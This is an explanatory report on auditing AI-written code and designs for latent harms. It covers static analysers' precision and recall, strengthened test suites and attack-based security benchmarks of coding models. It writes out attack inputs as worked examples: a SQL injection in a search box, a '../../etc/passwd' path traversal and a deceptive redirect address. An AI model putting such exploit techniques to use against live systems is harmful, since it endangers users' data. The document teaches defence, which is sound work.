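# Auditing AI-produced code, designs and documents for harms that appear only after deployment

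## What a latent harm is and how an audit is scored

AI systems now produce a large share of the programs, web pages, designs and documents that people use. According to *AI and Secure Code Generation* (Aitel and Geer, 2025), language models were writing about a quarter of the new code at Google at the end of 2024. The share has risen a good deal since, and checking has not become easier at the same pace. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *GUITAR-Bench* that the bottleneck in software has moved from writing code to verifying it.

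An audit is a search through a finished product, before release, for faults that will hurt somebody afterwards. The product, whether a program, an interface, a design or a document, is called the artifact. A latent harm is damage that occurs only in use but whose cause is already in the artifact at release. Faults that show up at once, such as a program that will not start or a page that comes up blank, can be found without an audit.

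Engineers had terms for most of this long before language models. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) separates a fault (the cause) from an error (the wrong internal state that the fault produces) and a failure (the point at which users get incorrect service). A fault that has not yet produced an error is dormant. A vulnerability is an internal fault that lets something outside the system do harm. Latent harm is somewhat broader than failure, because a checkout page can deliver exactly the service its owner asked for and still trick customers out of their money.

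### What sets the harm off

The most useful way to distinguish latent harms is by their triggers. The term comes from IBM, where Chillarege, Bhandari and colleagues (1992), in *Orthogonal Defect Classification*, defined a trigger as "a condition that allows a defect to surface". They recorded triggers because customers put a product through circumstances that its testers never reproduced, such as recovery after a crash or a new hardware platform. If the triggers in the field differ from those in testing, the tests are missing some of the conditions that expose defects. For faults that corrupted memory in IBM's MVS operating system, the main trigger was boundary conditions, meaning values at the edge of what the code expects. Timing, which was commonly blamed, triggered only 12.4% of these faults. Close reading of the code would therefore find more of them than testing on a wider range of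 hardware, for the same money or less.

The trigger that gets the most attention in AI-produced artifacts is an attacker. Aitel and Geer distinguish a hazard from a risk. A flaw that lets outsiders overwrite a program's memory is a hazard, and it becomes a risk only if an attacker can get hostile data to it. The same line of code can therefore be dangerous in one product and harmless in another.

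A rare input is enough to trigger other faults. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) uses the leap year as its running example. A year divisible by 4 is a leap year unless it is divisible by 100 and not by 400. A program that checks only for divisibility by 4 is right for every year from 1901 to 2099 but wrong for 1900. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 87 types of problem that developers attribute to AI-written code, and unhandled edge cases are among the frequent ones. In one conversation from the study, the generated code crashed because it did not handle incoming data that lacked a certain list.

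Their catalogue also includes faults that surface under load or after a later change to the code: two processes that interfere when they run at the same time, inefficient solutions, and changes that break something elsewhere. In the IBM data, most of the field faults in DB2, then a young database product, surfaced under stress or heavy workload, while those in the older IMS had a more even mix of triggers.

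Sometimes a person's action triggers the harm without any malfunction. For example, a user may make a choice on a misleading screen. Mathur and Acar (2019), in *Dark Patterns at Scale*, define dark patterns as interface designs that benefit a service by "coercing, steering, or deceiving users" into decisions they did not intend and that may harm them. A reader may also rely on a false statement in a document. This can happen long after the document is accepted, because people accept documents without reading them and a false clause does no harm until someone needs it. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) discusses what lawyers call the signing-without-reading problem.

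### A shop with three faults

Suppose a small retailer asks a coding assistant for an online shop and gets one that works.

The generated code for the shop's search box builds a database query by pasting the customer's text between two quotation marks. An attacker can type a quotation mark followed by database commands. The extra mark ends the text early, and the database runs the rest as an instruction, such as one to list every customer's name and address. This attack is called SQL injection. At the checkout, a newsletter box is already ticked. The refund policy, which the same assistant wrote, declares all sales final, although the law where the shop trades gives online buyers a right to return goods.

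Published studies describe harms like these. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) lists SQL injection among the flaws found in generated programs that otherwise work correctly. *DECEPTICON* (2025), a study of dark patterns and web agents, counts pre-checked boxes for add-ons as a recognised deceptive pattern. *Deception at Scale* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment by Krauß and colleagues in which every site GPT-4 generated had at least one dark pattern when the prompt called for more purchases or newsletter sign-ups.

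The retailer now tries out the shop. She searches for a blue mug, buys it and opens the refund page, and everything works. Next she runs ordinary functional tests, which *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) describes as checking the behaviour that the task requires on valid inputs. The search for "blue mug" returns blue mugs, an order placed with the box ticked adds the buyer's address to the mailing list, and the refund link opens the refund page. All three tests pass. Searches for a thousand more product names would also pass, because no product name contains an attack.

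The same thing happens in experiments. *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026) examined three programs by the model Kimi-2.6 that reassemble a network message from its fragments. Each passed the full public test suite, but attacks succeeded against them in 8 of 9, 8 of 9 and 6 of 7 conclusive attempts. The code sorted and joined the fragments without checking for overlap, though the protocol note listed the overlap rule. The tests checked for correct reassembly but never required the code to reject fragments. Three programs are a small sample, but a broader benchmark, BaxBench, had a similar result. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that BaxBench ran real exploits against generated server programs and broke into around half of the functionally correct ones.

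Tests can even make matters worse. Attacks on another model's web programs in *When Talk Isn't Code* succeeded 25% of the time when the model had no tests to work with, and 42% of the time when it had tests and passed every functional one. Repairs aimed at passing the tests can open new weaknesses in the code they touch. (The rate was back at 25% in a further configuration, so this is a possibility and hardly a law.)

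### What counts as wrong

An oracle is whatever is used to judge whether an observed behaviour is right or wrong. It can be a specification, a reference program, a proof or a person. Running the leap-year program on 1900 is easy, but a tester also needs a way to know whether its answer is right. For most real programs no one has the right answers ready, which testers call the oracle problem.

A test can reach a fault and trigger it but still miss it if there is no oracle, meaning a way to tell whether the output is correct. Wang and colleagues put defects into their test apps, including one that made a Roman numeral converter drop the final I. An AI agent assigned to find bugs converted 421, got CDXX instead of CDXXI, noted that the converter was working normally, and moved on.

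Mughal and Bilal sort oracles by where their authority comes from, and one of their seven sources, the existing code, can mislead auditors. An oracle built from what the code does now will catch later changes to it, but no bug that is already there. Models easily make this mistake when they write tests. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites a study in which tests generated from faulty code inherited the faults, and the share of faults they detected fell from 25% to about 14%.

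People also don't always agree on the oracle. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) notes that one engineer's or user's oracle may differ from another's, but does not address the problem. An audit of the shop has to address it. Everyone would agree that a search box should not expose the customer list, but for the refund policy the oracle is the law, which the retailer may never have read. The ticked newsletter box is correct by her specification and wrong by her customers' standards, so an auditor has to decide whose oracle applies before counting the box as a fault.

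### The arithmetic of misses

Once there is an oracle, two ratios describe how well a check performs:

recall = real faults that the check reports ÷ all real faults

precision = reports that are real faults ÷ all reports

A real fault that the check fails to report is a false negative, or miss. Low precision wastes the auditor's time on false alarms, while low recall means that many faults are missed and can hurt people after release.

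Recall has two parts, because a check can miss a fault in two quite different ways. It may be unable to detect that type of fault at all, or it may detect the type in general and overlook this instance. Coverage is the share of faults that belong to types the method is able to detect. (Programmers also use the word for the share of code that a test suite runs, which is something else.) Since a method never reports a fault outside its coverage,

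overall recall = coverage × recall within coverage

Take an artifact with 100 faults and a method with 60% coverage and 70% recall within it. Sixty of the faults are of types that the method can detect, and it reports 70% of those, which is 42. Overall recall is 42%. The number of faults that get through follows directly:

expected escapes = number of faults × (1 − overall recall)

Here 58 faults escape. The method overlooked 18 of them and could not have reported the other 40, because they are of types it does not cover. Even perfect performance on the types it does cover would raise overall recall only to 60%. The formula also helps readers avoid mistaking recall within coverage for overall recall, a common error when a benchmark contains only the types of fault that a tool looks for. Anyone who took the 70% for overall recall would expect 30 escapes instead of 58. In the shop example,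 a scanner that catches every injection flaw but checks neither checkboxes nor policies has perfect recall within its coverage but finds only one of the three faults.

Wang and colleagues' results split in the same way, with a slightly different first factor. They had AI agents click through 20 web apps to find 95 defects, with no list of things to check. The best agent, Claude Code running Opus 5.5, got the location of 90 defects (94.7%) onto its screen and reported 69 of those (76.7%), for an overall recall of 72.6%. Only five of the 26 defects it missed were in places it never reached, so more exploration would help much less than better judgement of what is on the screen.

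Recall is the proportion of faults an audit catches, so the number that escape depends just as much on how many there were to begin with. Aitel and Geer rank whether bugs are sparse or dense first among the unknowns about software. At 42% recall, an artifact with six faults ships with three or four, and one with 6,000 ships with 3,480. Counts of harms that investigators have traced to AI-written code give only a minimum for the total.

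### Why recall is the hard one

An auditor can measure precision from the reports alone, by checking all of them or a random sample and counting how many describe real faults. To measure recall, she needs a list of all the faults, including those no one has found, and if she had that list she would not need the audit.

Studies of security tools repeatedly face this problem. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) computes recall on a set of known vulnerabilities. For real projects, where no one knew how many vulnerabilities there were, it could only estimate the share of false alarms in a sample of warnings. *ABSENTIA* (2026), a detector for pages and functions that the wrong users can reach, scores recall against vulnerabilities that people had already disclosed, and precision by having an independent verifier confirm each finding. This approach is sensible, but disclosed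 vulnerabilities are ones that somebody has found, and a tool may do worse on the rest.

An incomplete list can also make precision look too low, if the scorer counts every report that isn't on the list as false. For this reason *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (2026), which presents a benchmark from the security vendor Snyk, treats its precision figures as lower bounds. Checking the reports themselves corrects the error in precision but not in recall.

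Precision and recall can differ widely. In *RealVuln* (2026), a comparison of security scanners, one scanner had a precision of 0.605 and a recall of 0.077, so most of its reports were real but it missed more than nine in ten vulnerabilities. Another had a precision of 0.388 and a recall of 0.809. A buyer who saw only precision would choose the first scanner, which is the wrong one for catching latent harms. Buyers often see neither figure. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 security analysers, found 182 papers that showed only that a tool detects something, compared with 43 that gave precision and 39 that gave recall.

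Researchers have two usual substitutes for the missing list. One is to plant defects in an artifact and count how many the check reports. Wang and colleagues collected 3,595 candidate bug fixes from real projects, had a language model distil them into 26 recurring patterns, and had a model write similar bugs into their test apps. A script then replayed the same clicks on the clean and altered versions, and a defect qualified only if its symptom appeared in the altered one. Human reviewers checked the 103 remaining defects and kept 95. Because the number of planted defects is known, recall on them can be calculated exactly, but how well the result carries over to natural faults depends on how closely the planted defects resemble them.

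The other substitute is expert labelling, where experts mark every fault they see in a set of artifacts. It suits faults that no script can confirm, such as the newsletter box. Chen and colleagues had four interaction designers annotate generated shop components against a published catalogue of deceptive designs. Mathur and Acar used software to help experts review about 53,000 product pages from about 11,000 shopping sites, and found 1,818 instances of dark patterns.

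Experts also miss faults, and any fault they all miss is left out of the total used to calculate recall. Suppose an interface has 50 faults, the experts list 40, and a detector reports 30 of those 40 and none of the other ten. Its measured recall is 75%, but its true recall is 60%. People sometimes disagree even about faults that are pointed out to them. Wang and colleagues gave reviewers the steps to reproduce each planted defect, and pairs of reviewers agreed on 85%.

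## Static analysis of generated code

Static analysis, the search for faults in source code without running it, is often the first security check on a generated program. It needs no database, test accounts or sample data, and it checks lines that no test runs. Many published figures on the security of AI-written code come from researchers running an analyser over thousands of samples and counting the warnings. Semgrep and GitHub's CodeQL both appear in many studies.

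### How an analyser finds a fault

CodeQL first parses the program, much as a compiler does, into a syntax tree that records what each piece of text is, such as a function call or its argument. It then uses the tree to build a data-flow graph, in which an arrow from one value to another means that the first can end up in the second. Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026) explain in *Security of LLM-generated Code* that the tool stores this information in a database, and that each security check is a query of it.

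A typical query looks for a path from a source, where outsiders' data enters the program, to a sink, an operation that is dangerous if the data is hostile. A path doesn't count if it goes through a sanitiser, which is code that makes the data harmless. The search box of the retailer's shop might look like this in Python:

```
term = request.args.get("q")
sql = "SELECT * FROM products WHERE name = '" + term + "'"
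db.execute(sql)
```

The first line is a source, because the customer chooses what `q` contains. The value moves into `term`, into the longer string `sql`, and finally into `db.execute`, which is a sink. Nothing along the way makes it harmless, so CodeQL reports an SQL injection and lists the steps. The usual fix is to send the database a command with a placeholder and pass the customer's text separately. The text then never becomes part of the command, and CodeQL finds no path.

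Morkonda and colleagues asked seven AI tools for a function that returns an image whose name appears in the web address. The code from Google's Gemini inserted the name directly into a file path, so a visitor who requested `../../etc/passwd` could read a system file, and CodeQL flagged it. The code from IBM's watsonx used a library function that blocks access to files outside the image folder, and CodeQL raised no such warning.

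Semgrep's basic method is simpler. A rule is a fragment of code with blanks in it, such as `db.execute("..." + $X)`, where `$X` stands for anything, and Semgrep reports each place where the program's syntax matches. Rules can also be written to trace data. A plain pattern like this one ignores where `$X` came from, so it works on fragments that don't show the source, but it also reports calls where `$X` is a fixed table name that no customer can change. It would miss the shop's search box, where the strings are joined one line before the call, unless someone had written a longer pattern for that case.

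### A fault with nothing to match

Suppose the shop has a page that shows an order. The code reads the order number from the web address, fetches the order with a safe placeholder query and displays it. It never checks that the order belongs to the customer requesting it, so anyone who changes the number can read a stranger's name and address.

Neither method can detect this fault, because every line is correct and the page is meant to have a path from the order number to the display. The fault is a missing permission check, and detecting it requires information about which pages are private. A general rule set doesn't include that information, but a team can supply it, for instance with a rule that every page about orders must call a particular permission check. A query can then find pages where the call is missing.

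*On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) includes a program by Gemini 2.0 Flash with an unused login check. The program defines a function that sends visitors to the login page if they have not logged in, but registers its "secret settings" page without applying that function.

Morkonda and colleagues ran CodeQL's standard queries on 567 snippets, generated from 81 prompts designed to provoke 12 types of weakness, and found no instances of six of the types. CodeQL had no query for three of those six: missing authentication, unrestricted file upload and poorly protected passwords. The researchers then asked the language model GPT-4o to look for all six types, and it reported 436 instances, compared with the 559 that CodeQL had reported for the other six. Nobody measured how many of GPT-4o's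 reports were correct, so 436 is not a count of CodeQL's misses. But 210 of the reports concerned passwords, largely ones that the code stored or compared as plain text, which a reader can quickly confirm.

The six types also included SQL injection, a textbook case for data-flow analysis. GPT-4o reported 51 instances and CodeQL reported none, although it has a query for this flaw. The query probably missed them because a snippet often receives the dangerous value as a function argument and contains no web request that the query can treat as a source. If so, the flaw is easier to detect in the finished shop's search box than in the same three lines in a coding assistant's chat window.

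An incorrect check can also hide a fault. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) describes code that redirects visitors to another page only if its address passes a test for the domain example.com. The address `https://example.com@evil.com` may pass, but a browser treats `example.com` as a user name and goes to evil.com. GPT-4o often presented this code as secure, and neither CodeQL nor Semgrep flagged it.

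### Recall against hand labels

These cases show that the tools miss things. To measure how often, someone has to read the code, including the code that the tools passed. Firouzi and Ghafari did this for 1,080 Python samples, ten for each of 108 tasks. GPT-4o had written, criticised and revised each sample, which earlier work had found to give safer code than other ways of prompting. Each task targets one weakness from a public list of the 25 most dangerous. One trained reviewer labelled every sample for its target weakness, and another independently labelled one sample per task. Their agreement was very high (a kappa of 0.94, where 1 is perfect).

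The reviewers found the target weakness in 39% of the samples. Measured against their labels, CodeQL had a recall of 0.34 and a precision of 0.67, while Semgrep had a recall of 0.54 and a precision of 0.52. When a sample counted as flagged only if both tools flagged it, recall was 0.30 and precision was 0.76.

Counts are easier to picture. The table converts these ratios into numbers per 100 samples, of which 39 are vulnerable. The last row follows from the other three. (Because of rounding, the rows don't all add up exactly.)

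| Rule for flagging a sample | Flagged | Rightly | Wrongly | Vulnerable but missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL flags it | 20 | 13 | 7 | 26 |
| Semgrep flags it | 40 | 21 | 19 | 18 |
| Both flag it | 15 | 12 | 4 | 27 |
| Either flags it | 45 | 23 | 22 | 16 |

CodeQL misses 26 of the 39 vulnerable samples. An auditor who fixed everything it reported would still ship two thirds of the vulnerable programs.

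Semgrep flags 40 samples, close to the true total of 39 vulnerable ones, but only because its 19 false alarms roughly offset its 18 misses. Anyone who compared only the totals would think it nearly perfect. Adding CodeQL catches only two more vulnerable samples and raises three more false alarms. The two tools mostly catch the same faults, and both miss 16 of the 39 vulnerable samples.

The labels cover only each sample's target weakness, and both tools gave many warnings about other weaknesses, so precision may be somewhat better than it looks. The recall figures come from short Python programs written by a 2024 model. Newer models may well make fewer obvious mistakes, and if the faults that remain are mostly missing checks, recall on their code could be even lower.

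### Correcting a raw count

Most scans come without hand labels and report only a flag rate, the share of programs with at least one warning. If the tool's precision and recall are known, a simple formula turns this into an estimate of the share that is really vulnerable:

true rate = flag rate × precision ÷ recall

Multiplying the flagged share of programs by the tool's precision removes the false alarms and leaves the share that the tool correctly caught. Dividing that by recall gives the share of all programs that are vulnerable. For CodeQL on the GPT-4o samples, 20% × 0.67 ÷ 0.34 gives 39%. This necessarily matches the actual rate in those samples, because precision and recall were both calculated from them.

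Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, searched public GitHub repositories in February 2024 for files with comments such as "by ChatGPT". They ran CodeQL on the Python, JavaScript and TypeScript files. Of the 7,117 files they could analyse, 861 (12.1%) had at least one security finding, with 4,241 findings in all. ChatGPT accounted for more than 90% of the files. Python had the highest rate, with findings in 16% to 19% of files depending on the AI tool, compared with about 9% for JavaScript. Applying the formula to the 12.1% gives 24%, but this assumes that the ratios carry over to this code.

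But a tool's precision also depends on how many of the programs are vulnerable, because every secure program is another chance for a false alarm. In the GPT-4o samples, CodeQL wrongly flagged 7 of the 61 secure programs, or 11%. Suppose this false-alarm rate and the recall of 0.34 both carry over to GitHub, and only six files in 100 are vulnerable. CodeQL would then flag two of the six and about ten of the other 94, for a total of 12 in 100, as Schreiber and Tippe observed. The same scan is therefore compatible with a true vulnerability rate of 24% if precision carries over and 6% if the false-alarm rate does.

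The 6% is probably too low, because the benchmark tasks revolve around risky operations and ordinary files contain fewer of them for a tool to flag wrongly. But 24% is no more reliable, because it requires a false-alarm rate about half that on the benchmark. Recall measured on 108 small exercises also may not hold for whole files in three languages. The formula is reasonable when the new code resembles the labelled code in its tasks, its mix of weaknesses and its share of vulnerable programs, and when the tool runs the same queries. Otherwise the auditor has to label her own random sample, drawn from both the programs the tool passed and those it flagged.

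The other 87.9% of files are not known to be secure. Schreiber and Tippe describe them only as having no identifiable vulnerabilities, and point out that static analysis can't detect logical flaws or faults that appear only during execution. Their sample is also unusual, since few professionals credit ChatGPT in a comment.

### Changes that were meant to help

Coding agents now also submit pull requests, which are proposed changes to existing projects that the maintainers can merge or reject. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) selected 675 security-related pull requests from 33,596 submitted by five coding agents. They ran Semgrep on each project before and after the change and kept only the warnings that the change added.

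Of the 675 pull requests, 104 (15.4%) added at least one warning, for a total of 853. More than a third of the warnings concerned inefficient regular expressions, text patterns that an attacker can make so slow to match that the program hangs. Command injection and path traversal were the next most common. The median affected request had three warnings and the worst had 109, so the share of requests affected is more informative than the total number of warnings.

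Maintainers merged 354 of the 675 requests. Based on the rates that Rabbi and colleagues give for each agent, about 51 of the merged requests (14%) added a warning, as did about 29 of the 219 that maintainers closed without merging (13%). These similar rates suggest that the kind of fault Semgrep detects had little effect on which requests were merged. Some of the warnings in the 51 merged requests will be false alarms that maintainers rightly ignored, but probably not all.

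The formula barely changes the 15.4%, because Semgrep's precision and recall on the GPT-4o samples were almost equal. With the same precision and recall here, only about 54 of the 104 flagged pull requests would have a real new fault, and Semgrep would have missed faults in about 46 others. But its false-positive rate can't also be the same. Semgrep wrongly flagged 19 of the 61 secure GPT-4o programs, or 31%, and at that rate it would have flagged far more than 15.4% of the pull requests even if all of them had been harmless. The correction is of little use here because a small change to a mature project is too different from a benchmark exercise.

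### Three errors in forty

In *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ways of adjusting a model's internal weights so that it writes safer code, and used CodeQL to judge the results. To check CodeQL's reliability, they inspected 40 programs by hand, half of which CodeQL had flagged. CodeQL was right about 37 of them, with a precision of 95% and a recall of 90.5%, far above the 67% and 34% that Firouzi and Ghafari found.

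The three errors were one false alarm and two misses. In the false alarm, the program writes a number into a 100-character space with a command that can overflow it. The number lies between 0 and 1 and has two decimals, so it can't come close to filling the space. One of the misses is another fault caused by a missing line, in a program that asks for memory and uses it without checking that it got any.

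Part of the gap comes from how Sun and colleagues drew the sample. They took equal numbers of flagged and unflagged programs, but in their main test CodeQL passed about 70% of the programs the unmodified models wrote. CodeQL's misses are all among the programs it passes, so a sample with too few of those undercounts misses. In the sample, 19 of the 20 flagged programs and 2 of the 20 unflagged ones were vulnerable. If CodeQL flags 30 of 100 programs and passes 70, then at these rates it catches 28.5 vulnerable programs and misses 7, which lowers recall from 90% to 80%. The rate for unflagged programs is also very imprecise because it comes from only 20 programs. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 30%, which would put recall below 60%.

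Most of the remaining difference is probably due to how well the queries covered the weaknesses being tested. Sun and colleagues chose their weaknesses and queries to match. Of their 41 queries, 12 had been written by earlier researchers for the test scenarios. Those researchers had also checked the queries by hand and reported two errors, which CodeQL's developers fixed. The models only completed programs whose opening lines were fixed, so the dangerous operation tended to appear where the query checks for it. Some of Firouzi and Ghafari's tasks come from the prompt collection that Morkonda and colleagues used, in which a quarter of the weakness types had no query.

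The two results are therefore compatible. Sun and colleagues measured something close to recall on the weaknesses that the queries cover, while Firouzi and Ghafari measured something closer to recall on all weaknesses. Auditors can use CodeQL with suitable queries to check whether a program contains one of a few well-understood weaknesses, but the lower figure is the better guide to whether the program is secure.

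### When the scanner supplies the answers

Many studies use tools that detect a limited range of flaws to judge the overall security or quality of generated code. Firouzi and Ghafari reviewed nine such papers from 2025 and found that five used CodeQL to help judge the code. Some of the researchers also inspected code by hand, but this doesn't always find flaws the tools missed. Tony and colleagues, for example, reviewed the tools' warnings and discarded the false ones, which improves precision but not recall.

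The benchmark counts a program as secure if CodeQL reports nothing, so it records vulnerable programs that CodeQL misses as secure. It therefore can't reveal CodeQL's weaknesses, and CodeQL itself would get a perfect score on it.

Static analysis can find no cases of a weakness even in code written for a scenario meant to provoke it. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues had five models complete programs in four programming languages and ten scenarios, each meant to provoke a particular weakness. CodeQL was their main tool for checking the 9,600 samples. Before any attempt to make the code safer, they recorded no dangerous file uploads and no exposure of sensitive information in the scenarios designed to provoke them, and they recorded missing authentication for only one model in one language. The lack of recorded upload weaknesses may not mean that the models handled uploads well. In a study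 by Morkonda and colleagues, GPT-4o flagged 130 unsafe uploads in 567 snippets, and the researchers' own inspection found no snippets that used the recommended defence, an isolated folder with restricted privileges.

To make the models safer, Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues trained them further on secure examples. They used CodeQL both to verify that the examples were free of weaknesses and to score the retrained models. The total severity of CodeQL's findings fell by about 80%. Some of this improvement must be real, since SQL injection disappeared completely. But training on code that passes CodeQL's checks may teach a model to avoid only the weaknesses that CodeQL detects. In the worst case, retraining would remove 80% of the faults CodeQL detects and none of the others. With 39 vulnerable programs, of which CodeQL detects 13, the reported number would fall from 13 to about 3, while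 the true number would fall only from 39 to about 29.

To check their results, the researchers also ran Semgrep on the same samples. Its findings overlapped with CodeQL's by 0.67, on a scale where 1 means identical. Two outside reviewers checked 96 samples, and their initial agreement with the first author's assessments was 0.94 and 0.78. The human check is more informative, because agreement between analysers reveals little about the flaws they miss. If both tools lack a rule for missing permission checks, neither will flag that flaw.

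The choice of tasks can also introduce circularity. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) compared 787,562 human-written functions with AI versions of the same functions. They then released CQBench, a benchmark of the 27,346 tasks most likely to produce findings from Semgrep or another analyser. The same pipeline scores new models. When they ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 of the tasks, about a third of its answers had security findings. This shows that a recent model still writes code that the analysers flag, but it does not estimate how often the model's code is vulnerable in general, because the tasks were selected only for problems that the analysers can detect.

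Comparisons between AI and human code are more reliable than absolute rates, but only if the tool misses the same share of flaws in both. Improta and colleagues found that AI code had more security findings than human code in Python and Java, and fewer severe ones in C. The AI functions were also about half as long. If Semgrep's recall differs between short, formulaic functions and long, complex ones, that difference accounts for some of the gap. Checking this requires labels from another source, such as human readers, working attacks or a formal prover, which has caught faults that these analysers missed.

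## Running and proving generated code

Static analysis examines a program's text without running it. An auditor can also run the program and watch what it does, or use a prover to check whether any input could make it misbehave. With either method, how much she finds depends largely on her oracle, the means of deciding whether the program's behavior is correct.

### Tests with the answers written in

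An example-based test pairs an input with the output its author expects. That expected output is the test's oracle. Passing the test gives no direct information about how the code behaves on any other input.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from Python projects, counts a coding agent's patch as correct if it passes tests from the developers who fixed the original problem. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes one such problem from the web framework Django. The patch had to send a database password to another program through a channel that accepts only text. The developers' fix converts the password to text first, but their test used the password "secret", which is already text, so twenty-five agent patches without the conversion passed. Those patches would fail for any user whose settings give the password as a number.

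To see how common this is, Yu and colleagues had GPT-5 write stronger tests for all 500 problems. The model first wrote new tests from the problem description and the human fix, then added tests for relevant lines that none of them ran. Finally, it wrote plausible but wrong fixes that passed the existing tests, and a test to reject each one. The new suites rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 previously passing patches from the 30 top-ranked agents. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

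Writing tests to catch the planted wrong fixes helped most. The first batch of tests exposed at least one bad patch in 190 problems. Adding tests that ran the lines the first batch had missed raised this only to 198, while adding tests aimed at the wrong fixes brought it to 251. A test can run a faulty line and still miss the fault if it has no way to tell whether the result is correct.

Stronger tests can also be wrong. In 53 of the 500 problems, the new tests required details of the human fix that a correct patch doesn't need. Yu and colleagues corrected these tests before counting rejected patches. Without those 53 problems, the tests would still reject 1,683 patches, or 15%.

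SWE-bench runs only the test files that the human fix changed. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) also ran the projects' other tests, and 7.8% of the patches that had passed SWE-bench failed. Patches that pass an agent's own tests can also be wrong. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) looked at 893 runs of the model Qwen3.6-27B in which the agent's own tests passed. Even when the agent had run the file or module that holds the hidden tests, 28% of its patches failed them.

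Wrong patches can still pass a strengthened test suite. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), new tests rejected 264 of 484 wrong patches that had passed earlier tests, but the other 220 still passed. Even a complete set of expected outputs can't expose a fault if the condition that triggers it never occurs in the test environment. *GameSWE* (2026) therefore checks agents' changes inside live games.

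### Attacks as tests

A security test attempts a known misuse and looks for the damage. In the retailer's shop, one test would try SQL injection in the search box and check whether customer records come back. Another would log in as one customer and request a different customer's order. The second test would catch the missing permission check, which CodeQL and Semgrep could not detect because there was no code to match. The oracle is an effect that should never occur, such as a leaked record, a file written outside its folder or a crash.

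A successful attack proves that a program has a fault. If the attack fails, the program may still have a form of the weakness that the attack didn't trigger, or a different weakness, as Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) point out in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*. *A.S.E 2.0* (2026) measured part of this problem and found that variants of the original attacks broke 7.3% of the programs that had resisted the originals.

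The same study compared attacks with static analysis on 28,984 working programs, and the two methods disagreed on 36.8%. Static analysis missed 40% of the programs that the attacks broke and flagged 27% of those they did not break. Some of these flags are presumably false alarms, while others may be real faults that the attacks failed to trigger. Auditors should use both methods if they have time.

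Security tests also have to examine how a program behaves, and many don't. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, started with a public collection of vulnerabilities and found that many of its tests only searched the source code for certain words, so a program could pass by including the right comment. Experts rewrote the tests to carry out real attacks. As a control, the researchers pasted the lines of the real fix into the vulnerable program as comments, and kept a task only if the security tests still failed that program.

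The main limit is that somebody has to think of the attack. In one of Wu and colleagues' tasks, the model Kimi-K3 rebuilt a service that imports settings from uploaded files. It wrote 33 checks, fixed a bug with corrupt archives, and passed all 14 hidden functional tests, but none of its checks used a hostile file. The code read the files with a library's default settings, which let a file create objects of any type it names, and all four hidden attacks succeeded.

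Attacks are also a strict test of repairs. *VulnRepairEval* (2025) counts a vulnerability as repaired only if the original attack no longer works. The best of 12 models, all from 2025 or earlier, repaired 5 of 23 vulnerabilities.

### Two scores for the same program

A program that does nothing resists every attack, so *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) argues that researchers must score function and security on the same program, and keep the hidden tests from the model while it works. Several benchmarks now test both, including *CWEval* (2025) for short functions and *BAXBENCH* (2025) for whole server applications.

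Wu and colleagues' benchmark has 450 tasks, based on 150 real vulnerabilities. The instructions describe what the code should do and never mention security. The table gives each model's results as percentages of all tasks. The gap is the share of tasks where the code works but fails the security tests.

| Model | Works | Works and passes security tests | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1 | 25.1 | 66.0 |
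| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1 | 24.7 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3 | 22.0 | 67.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1 | 21.3 | 65.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6 | 18.0 | 55.6 |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3 | 16.4 | 74.9 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has the smallest gap only because fewer of its programs work. Among working programs, its share of secure ones is about the same as for Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3. (Several of the researchers work at Alibaba, which makes Qwen3.8-Max, and that model also helped write the tests and instructions. Its middling scores suggest that it gained little from this.)

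The gap depends heavily on the tasks. De Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, ran CWEval on 32 models, with 100 attempts at each task. For the newest flagship models, the gap ranged from 13 points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On Wu and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol's gap was 64 points. Each CWEval task requires a single function, whereas Wu and colleagues favoured vulnerabilities with large fixes in large projects, and a program had to withstand every attack in its suite, about seven on average. Neither figure is an estimate of how much ordinary AI-written code is vulnerable.

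When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for secure code, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's programs that were both working and secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. But some weaknesses hardly improved. In the main run, the six models together avoided memory faults in 34.3% of attempts, server-side request forgery (where an attacker makes the server fetch an address the attacker chose) in 2.4%, and exposure of private information in 0.7%. Wu and colleagues' explanation is that good programmers routinely add memory checks, whereas the other defences depend on a policy that the instructions never state, such as which data a reply may contain. An auditor has the same difficulty, because she can't test code against a policy until someone has decided on one.

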